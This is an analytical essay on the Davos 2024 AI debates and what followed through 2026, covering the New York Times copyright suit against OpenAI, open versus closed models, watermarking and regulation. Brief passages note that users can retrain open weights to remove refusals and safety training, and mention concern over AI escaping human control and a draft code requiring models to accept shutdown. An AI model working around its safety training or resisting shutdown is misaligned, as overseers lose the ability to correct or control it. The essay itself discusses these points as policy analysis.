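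An offer to do without Times articles in future also doesn't settle what OpenAI owes for the past, because the Times was suing over articles it said the company had already copied.

Zakaria also objected, rightly, that OpenAI might be happy to do without any specific source, but without any data it would have no facts to train on. OpenAI could tell each newspaper, novelist and photographer that their work made no difference, and this would be nearly true, but it could not build GPT-4 with none of their work.

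OpenAI had in effect conceded this in written evidence to a House of Lords committee, which newspapers reported that same month. It said that copyright covers virtually every kind of human expression and that training today's leading models without copyrighted material would be "impossible". That does not contradict Altman's claim, because a company can need copyrighted work in general without needing any one owner's. But a listener in Davos could easily have concluded that OpenAI could manage without other people's copyrighted work altogether.

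Altman told Zakaria that AI's need for training data would shrink. He expected models to take "smaller amounts of higher-quality data", think harder about it and learn more. He said nobody needs 2,000 biology textbooks to learn high-school biology. One or three might be enough, and the 2,001st would hardly help.

Developers at first used more data instead. Meta had trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, and three months after Davos it released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion. Even if Altman is eventually right, authors wouldn't necessarily lose out. A company that needs only three textbooks will want very good ones. Unless many other books were just as good, their authors could ask for more money than people who wrote 2,000 interchangeable ones.

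He ended by discussing payment. Someone who reads a physics textbook may go and do physics with what they learned, he said, and people consider that "kind of" okay. But if OpenAI was going to teach someone else physics with your textbook and lesson plans, it would like to find a way to pay you. He also wanted pay for people who helped teach the models to depend on how successful the models became. He did not say how anyone would work out the shares, which would be hard if no single source makes a measurable difference.

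### The case by the end of 2026

In April 2025, a dozen similar cases went to one judge, Sidney Stein, in Manhattan. The New York Times is now one of five groups of news publishers in the case, and together they claim more than 10.8 million works. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts think it used only 6.3 million of these in training.

Most of the case depends on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts weigh four factors, and OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September, takes them in turn:

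- **Purpose of the use:** the newspapers wrote for human readers, while OpenAI extracted patterns of language and facts in order to build something new.
- **Nature of the work:** news is mostly fact, and nobody owns facts. Some of the articles are little more than lists, such as the sports results for 13 July 1941.
- **Amount copied:** OpenAI may have copied whole articles, but it designed its models not to show them to users.
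- **Effect on the market:** the Times has more subscribers than ever, and over 95% of its articles in the case are older than OpenAI.

The company also had new evidence about the near-verbatim outputs. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 (0.00012%) that repeated a publisher's text word for word. The publishers' experts found similarly low rates, and the longest passages were 29 and 43 words. When those experts used more than 250 million prompts to try to force the models to repeat articles, they got part of the text for fewer than 2.6% of the works they tested.

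This is good evidence that ordinary users rarely get a newspaper article out of ChatGPT. The percentage looks especially small because most people don't ask about old news. If a billion users each had one conversation a week, the same rate would still give about 1,200 copied passages a week, though mostly short ones. More importantly, it doesn't address the publishers' main complaint, that OpenAI copied their archives to build a competitor, because a competitor can take a newspaper's readers without repeating any of its sentences.

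The publishers therefore focused much of their effort on the fourth factor. They calculated that generating a million 500-word articles with AI would cost about $6,800, and cited a business that ran 200 AI-generated publications with four employees. Large numbers of cheap articles could reduce what real ones earn even if none of them is a copy. OpenAI's economist found that people who took up ChatGPT did not visit the publishers' websites any less. The Times's growth is weaker evidence for OpenAI, because the newspaper might otherwise have gained more subscribers.

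Earlier rulings help OpenAI, but not decisively. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training of models on books was fair use. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the Times replies that the authors in those cases did not show that AI products were competing with their work, and that Stein should follow the higher courts instead. The judge in Anthropic's case also did not excuse its use of pirated books, and the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a settlement that a court approved in July 2026.

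The Trump administration sided with OpenAI in early September. AFP's *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026) quotes the Justice Department saying that the benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm". A Times spokesman accused the government of siding with "trillion-dollar AI companies" against American creators. On 6 November, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Five days later he had not yet ruled on fair use, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). Any trial would probably be in 2027.

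### What became of the promise to pay

OpenAI did pay some publishers. It had already made agreements with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer in 2023. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that more than 20 publications joined them in 2024, including The Atlantic, Condé Nast, Vox Media and News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal. Axios, which hosted Altman that week, now discloses a licensing agreement with OpenAI whenever it reports on the lawsuit.

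These are private contracts with companies large enough to negotiate, and most people whose writing went into the training data have none. The contracts fall well short of the "new economic models that work for the whole world" that Altman called for on stage.

OpenAI has argued in court that it need not pay even for the kind of use Altman said he wanted to pay for. ChatGPT can now search the web, read news pages and answer in its own words with links, and OpenAI says this is fair use too. If the court disagrees, OpenAI's fallback argument is that publishers gave implied permission until they blocked its software from their sites, which the Times took nearly a year to do. Altman had spoken of displaying the newspapers' own content, so the company can say that writing a fresh summary is different, although the difference is small to a user who wants to know what happened at Davos today.

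Some outsiders accept OpenAI's case on training but not on displaying content in answers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. On that view, Altman was right to separate training from display, and OpenAI most needs a licence for display.

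He had also hoped to send readers to publishers. The publishers' brief cites figures from the head of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. In June 2025, OpenAI's software collected 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent back, compared with 18 for Google. OpenAI collected some of those pages for training, which doesn't send visitors to websites, so the ratio exaggerates how rarely people click on ChatGPT's links. It still suggests that publishers without a contract were getting very little in return.

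## What did they want done about open models and regulation?

The New York Times lawsuit was partly a dispute about how much a few AI companies should control. LeCun and Clegg's answer was that companies should give models away, as Meta did, and that governments should let them. Most of LeCun's panel leaned the same way. Nadella and the politicians talked more about rules, and Suleyman wanted some rules to cover open and closed models alike.

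### The case for open models

LeCun said that technology everybody builds on ends up open, as the software that runs the internet did, because open software is safer and improves faster. He thought AI had advanced quickly because researchers published results and code that anyone could reuse. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he complained that OpenAI had benefited from this shared work and then "just clammed up".

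He also expected AI assistants to supply nearly all of people's information one day, and he did not want "a small number of private companies" to control them. Clegg said on his own panel that it was unsustainable for only a handful of West Coast companies to run the technology. He wanted people in poorer countries to be able to use it without first spending tens of billions of dollars on computing.

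In his post for Meta, Clegg added that thousands of outside developers find faults much faster than a company's own team would. As an example, he said Meta had submitted Llama 2 to DEF CON, a hackers' conference, for more than 2,500 people to attack. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic submitted closed models to the same event, so the example doesn't show a benefit unique to open models.

The comparison with internet software is also weaker than it looks. Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer can read open-source code, find the faulty line and correct it for everyone, and a developer who learns of a fault cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Researchers can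 still do far more with downloaded weights than with a chatbot's replies, because they can look inside the model and retrain it without asking permission.

Both men were speaking for Meta. LeCun called openness "the stance that Meta" had adopted, along with most academics and many start-ups, and Clegg wrote in his post that it was "in our own interests too". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that interest later that year. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, quotes him saying that releasing Llama doesn't undercut Meta's revenue "like it does for closed providers", since Meta doesn't depend on selling access to models. The arguments may still be right, but Meta gave up little by accepting them, and its policy could change if its business does.

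### How far the others would go

Ng argued that intelligence, human or artificial, usually makes societies richer, so more people should have it even if some misuse it. He doubted that infrastructure becomes open by itself, since everyone in AI depends on closed chip designs. He thought governments would decide the outcome, and he worried about who was lobbying them. In Washington, he said, he could "almost feel the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars" behind lobbying for rules that would burden open models, which some companies would rather not compete with.

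Lee feared that students, researchers and hobbyists would have nothing to learn on if one or two companies owned all the models. He said he was "absolutely against regulation", but did not make clear whether he meant all AI regulation or only limits on open models.

Gomez and Koller wanted both open and closed models. Koller said a model designed for one purpose may be a poor foundation for another, so inventors need strong open models to build on, but she accepted that companies would keep some of their work private. Gomez thought hackers and experimenters should have open models while businesses kept the right to sell closed ones, and Lee agreed. Gomez and Lee both ran companies that built models, and Gomez's sold them to businesses, so the right to keep a model closed mattered more to them than to Meta.

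Gomez also said he didn't know many people who wanted to forbid open models. Thompson replied that President Biden's executive order would have much the same effect as a ban, because no small open-source company could afford the lawyers to comply. This was an exaggeration, since the order's main reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, several times the outside estimates for GPT-4, and any company that could afford that much compute could also afford lawyers. President Trump revoked the order a year later.

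Criminals can download open models, but LeCun told the World Economic Forum's podcast that "the bad guys" would get the technology one way or another, and that slowing research would only help them catch up. "If you stay ahead, you have countermeasures that are better than their attacks," he said. He pointed to Meta's use of AI against disinformation and terrorist propaganda. Clegg made the same case, saying that only one in 10,000 pieces of content on Facebook was now hate speech and that AI was the sole reason for the improvement. Suleyman reminded him that Facebook also had human moderators.

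Meta can install a better filter across all of Facebook in a day. But a hospital running old software isn't protected by a defence somebody else has invented, and no filter can contain a pathogen after its release. A company that publishes its best model also has a harder time staying ahead of attackers, because they then have the model too.

The attacks of autumn 2026 fit both sides of this argument. CyberScoop (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. So LeCun was right that defences would exist,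 but he said less about the people who don't use them, or about closed models, which attackers also used.

### Meta changes course twice

In July 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open-source AI was "necessary for a positive AI future". A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Meta released its next important model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026.

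Zuckerberg then returned to supporting open models. In a 6,500-word essay in August 2026, he argued that the biggest risk from AI is that one government or company gets too much power over it (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026), and he promised new open releases. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggested a commercial motive too. Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and Chinese open models were getting close to the best American ones.

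Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) explains that a person can run the model at home on two linked Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them, and that its licence sets some limits on commercial use. Jiemian News' *Meta发布开源AI模型，核心尖端技术保持闭源* (2026) reported that, by Meta's own account, the model was weaker than one the company had unveiled earlier that week, and that Meta was keeping its most advanced technology closed. Meta had argued for openness at Davos, but it was now doing roughly what Gomez had recommended there.

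Clegg had limited his case to the models of 2024, and said that autonomous systems would be a different matter. Meta built Muse Spark Open to work as an agent on long tasks, and still released it. Before the release, Meta gave the model extra safety training and tested it for the most severe risks under Meta's own framework, and the model met the framework's thresholds for release. These are sensible checks, but people who have a model's weights can train it further to undo its safety training.

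By 2026, the lead in open models had moved to China. At Davos, Thompson teased the panel about the supposedly terrible prospect of a Chinese model built on American infrastructure by "a French guy". He was describing the model from Lee's company, which used the design of Meta's Llama. *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), includes a timeline of key open models. Those listed for 2023 all came from Meta or the French company Mistral, and those for the first seven months of 2026 are all Chinese.

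*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models take to match the scores of closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177. LeCun was therefore right that open models could keep up with a few rich companies on the West Coast, but he didn't mention that the companies keeping up might be mostly Chinese. Zuckerberg now uses their success to argue for helping American open models, though he opposes restricting foreign ones. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

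### Suleyman's dangerous abilities

When Clegg said it was better to regulate risks than the technology, Suleyman pointed out that Clegg had just named autonomy as what would change his mind. If so, regulators would need to watch for it. In the World Economic Forum transcript, Suleyman says they should regulate capabilities as well as applications, because anyone can observe and measure whether a system can plan, book or buy things. He saw this as an addition to the EU's approach, which sorts uses of AI by risk.

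Varadkar thought the main responsibility lay with the person who misuses a tool. Suleyman partly agreed, because it is hard to stop someone doing bad things with a laptop. But he said developers of both open and closed models should remove a few abilities, such as making anthrax, "at source".

This is harder with an open model. The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse and can watch what customers ask. A user who has the weights of an open model can retrain it to stop refusing, so the developer has to keep the dangerous knowledge out of it.

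Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, tried this in 2026 by leaving material about cyberattacks out of K3.1 Pro's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous model had scored 33%. Most of the ability survived, probably because hacking depends largely on programming skill, which customers want. Making a biological weapon may depend more on specialised facts, which would be easier to leave out. Suleyman's proposal is most promising for abilities that have few legitimate uses.

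### Whose values should an AI follow?

Altman told Zakaria that getting an AI to follow a set of values was easier than deciding who chooses them. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he asked what the defaults and limits should be and how they should differ between countries, but he didn't answer. He said only that it was up to companies like his to find a way to get society's views.

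He had been more specific the day before, in his interview with Axios. He said future products would allow "quite a lot of individual customization" and give different answers to people with different values, possibly depending on where they lived. He thought differences between users mattered more than differences between countries. He said this customization would make many people uncomfortable and OpenAI would have to accept some uses it disliked, but it would refuse if a country wanted the system to say that all gay people should be killed.

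LeCun didn't want one company to set those limits for everyone. He proposed that groups with different languages, cultures and values should each adapt an open model to make their own assistant, for the same reason that societies need a diverse press. Suleyman expected a similar variety whether or not anyone planned it, with millions of AIs reflecting the values of the organisations that made them.

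Altman's proposal gives OpenAI a great deal of power over what much of the world can ask and hear, even if it uses that power well. LeCun's proposal spreads the power out, but then nobody can enforce the limit in Altman's example, because the government could train its own assistant.

The diversity LeCun wanted also depends on which models people build on. China requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese companies now make most of the leading open models. Users can undo some of that influence by retraining. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity retrained a model from China's DeepSeek to discuss subjects it had avoided, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Some small languages have benefited too. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that is building speech models for Māori, which has almost no commercial market.

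Kuleba, Ukraine's foreign minister, raised a problem that neither scheme solves. He said a search engine shows people links to several opinions, while an assistant gives them only one. He asked what would happen if a rogue state spent billions on filling the internet with propaganda that models then learned from. Suleyman thought the answer depended on who paid for the assistant. He preferred assistants that users pay for, because advertisers who fund an assistant are its real customers. Clegg replied that advertising lets a farmer in Bangladesh use the same product as a Wall Street banker.

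### Watermarks and the 2024 elections

Several speakers were nervous about the elections due in more than 60 countries in 2024. Clegg's most urgent request to governments concerned fake images and videos. He wanted them to "force the pace" on common standards for invisible watermarking, a hidden signal that lets software recognise AI-generated material. This request was the headline of Krupa and Hersey (2024), *AI watermarking ‘most urgent task’ for regulators, Meta’s Clegg warns*. Clegg argued that nobody can regulate what they can't detect, and that each company was using its own method. He wanted smaller developers to adopt the standards as well as the big platforms.

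LeCun was less hopeful, telling the Forum's podcast that no technical solution had really emerged and that people hadn't even settled whether to mark the fakes or the genuine recordings. Marking genuine ones would require every maker of cameras and editing software to cooperate. He expected the public to learn to distrust doubtful videos, much as they had learned to ignore spam.

Clegg's support for open models conflicts with his call for a common watermarking standard. Someone who runs an open image generator on their own computer can often delete the step that adds the watermark. The standard would mainly identify images made by people who use ordinary commercial products and have no reason to hide that the images are AI-generated.

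On 21 January, two days after the Forum closed, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in that week's primary. The watermarks Clegg had asked for, in images and videos, would not have applied to these audio calls.

But AI misinformation did not flood the elections as people had feared. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated around the year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. They thought that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta's figure covers only what fact-checkers noticed on its own platforms, and they were most likely to miss the best fakes. Still,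 no one has shown that deepfakes decided a major election that year.

Gomez had worried more about bots that make an idea look popular. The closest case was in Romania, where in December 2024 the constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated TikTok campaign. Those reports described networks of accounts and paid influencers, neither of which required advanced AI.

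Governments have since written the labelling rules that Clegg wanted, though not one common standard:

- **China** has required both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.
- **The EU's** AI Act requires developers to mark such content in a form that software can detect. The duty was due to begin in August 2026, and lawmakers agreed to allow a few more months for systems already on the market.
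- **California** set the same month for a law requiring large developers to include hidden labels and offer a free detection tool. From 2028 it also requires makers of new cameras to let users mark genuine recordings, which is the part LeCun said would take a while.

### Nadella's scheme and the rules of 2026

Nadella told Schwab that governments were converging on the same few ideas. In the World Economic Forum transcript, he sets out three kinds of rule:

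- **Before launch:** developers of large models should test them rigorously, including by having people try to make them misbehave.
- **In use:** existing regulators should apply their own rules, so that AI in a hospital follows health regulations and AI in a bank follows financial ones.
- **Before training:** safety rules should apply "before anybody uses lots of compute to produce something". Nadella's reason was that AI might become able to improve itself and people might lose control of it.

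The third rule is the most demanding. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a regulator would have to judge the developer's security, plans and predictions of what the model will be able to do. The second rule has a gap that Suleyman's proposal would help to fill. Nadella mentioned bioterrorism as a present danger that rules on applications should deal with, but requiring approval from a health regulator would not stop terrorists, because they would not apply for it.

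Nadella thought global norms were very desirable because the problems were global, but he didn't know whether they would lead to a new agency. Varadkar wanted both a treaty and an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, though he admitted that treaties are hard to get. Hunt preferred a "light touch", because strict rules might "kill the golden goose before it has a chance to grow". He made an exception for AI that helps rogue actors build nuclear weapons, and he wanted to talk to China. Edtstadler, the Austrian minister, had heard companies promise to manage without laws before, and said social media companies had told her in 2020 that they were already removing hatred by themselves.

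The agency Varadkar wanted doesn't exist. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but the treaty provides no inspectors. The EU has come closest to Nadella's scheme. Its AI Act regulates uses by risk and requires developers of the most powerful general models to test them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but the exemption does not cover models in this top group (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). The EU has therefore not regulated open models out of existence, which LeCun feared, but it treats the strongest ones much like closed models, as Suleyman wanted.

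American rules are more scattered. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). A federal executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to new models. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes this as licensing in practice.

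Microsoft has also drafted rules for its own models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes the September draft, which requires the models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The draft addresses the loss of control that Nadella mentioned to Schwab, but Microsoft had not yet used it in training.

Some laboratories now ask for stricter laws than their leaders proposed at Davos. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training, which would put Nadella's third rule into law. In September, Altman had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Zuckerberg, by contrast, wrote in August that delaying American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead. He would rather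 give the government early access so that it can fix security weaknesses without delaying the public release, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Ng had made a similar accusation in Davos. Lawmakers can partly address it by exempting small companies, as New York's law does by covering only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold protects the start-ups and hobbyists Lee worried about, but it could also exempt a company that gives away a very powerful model and earns little from it.
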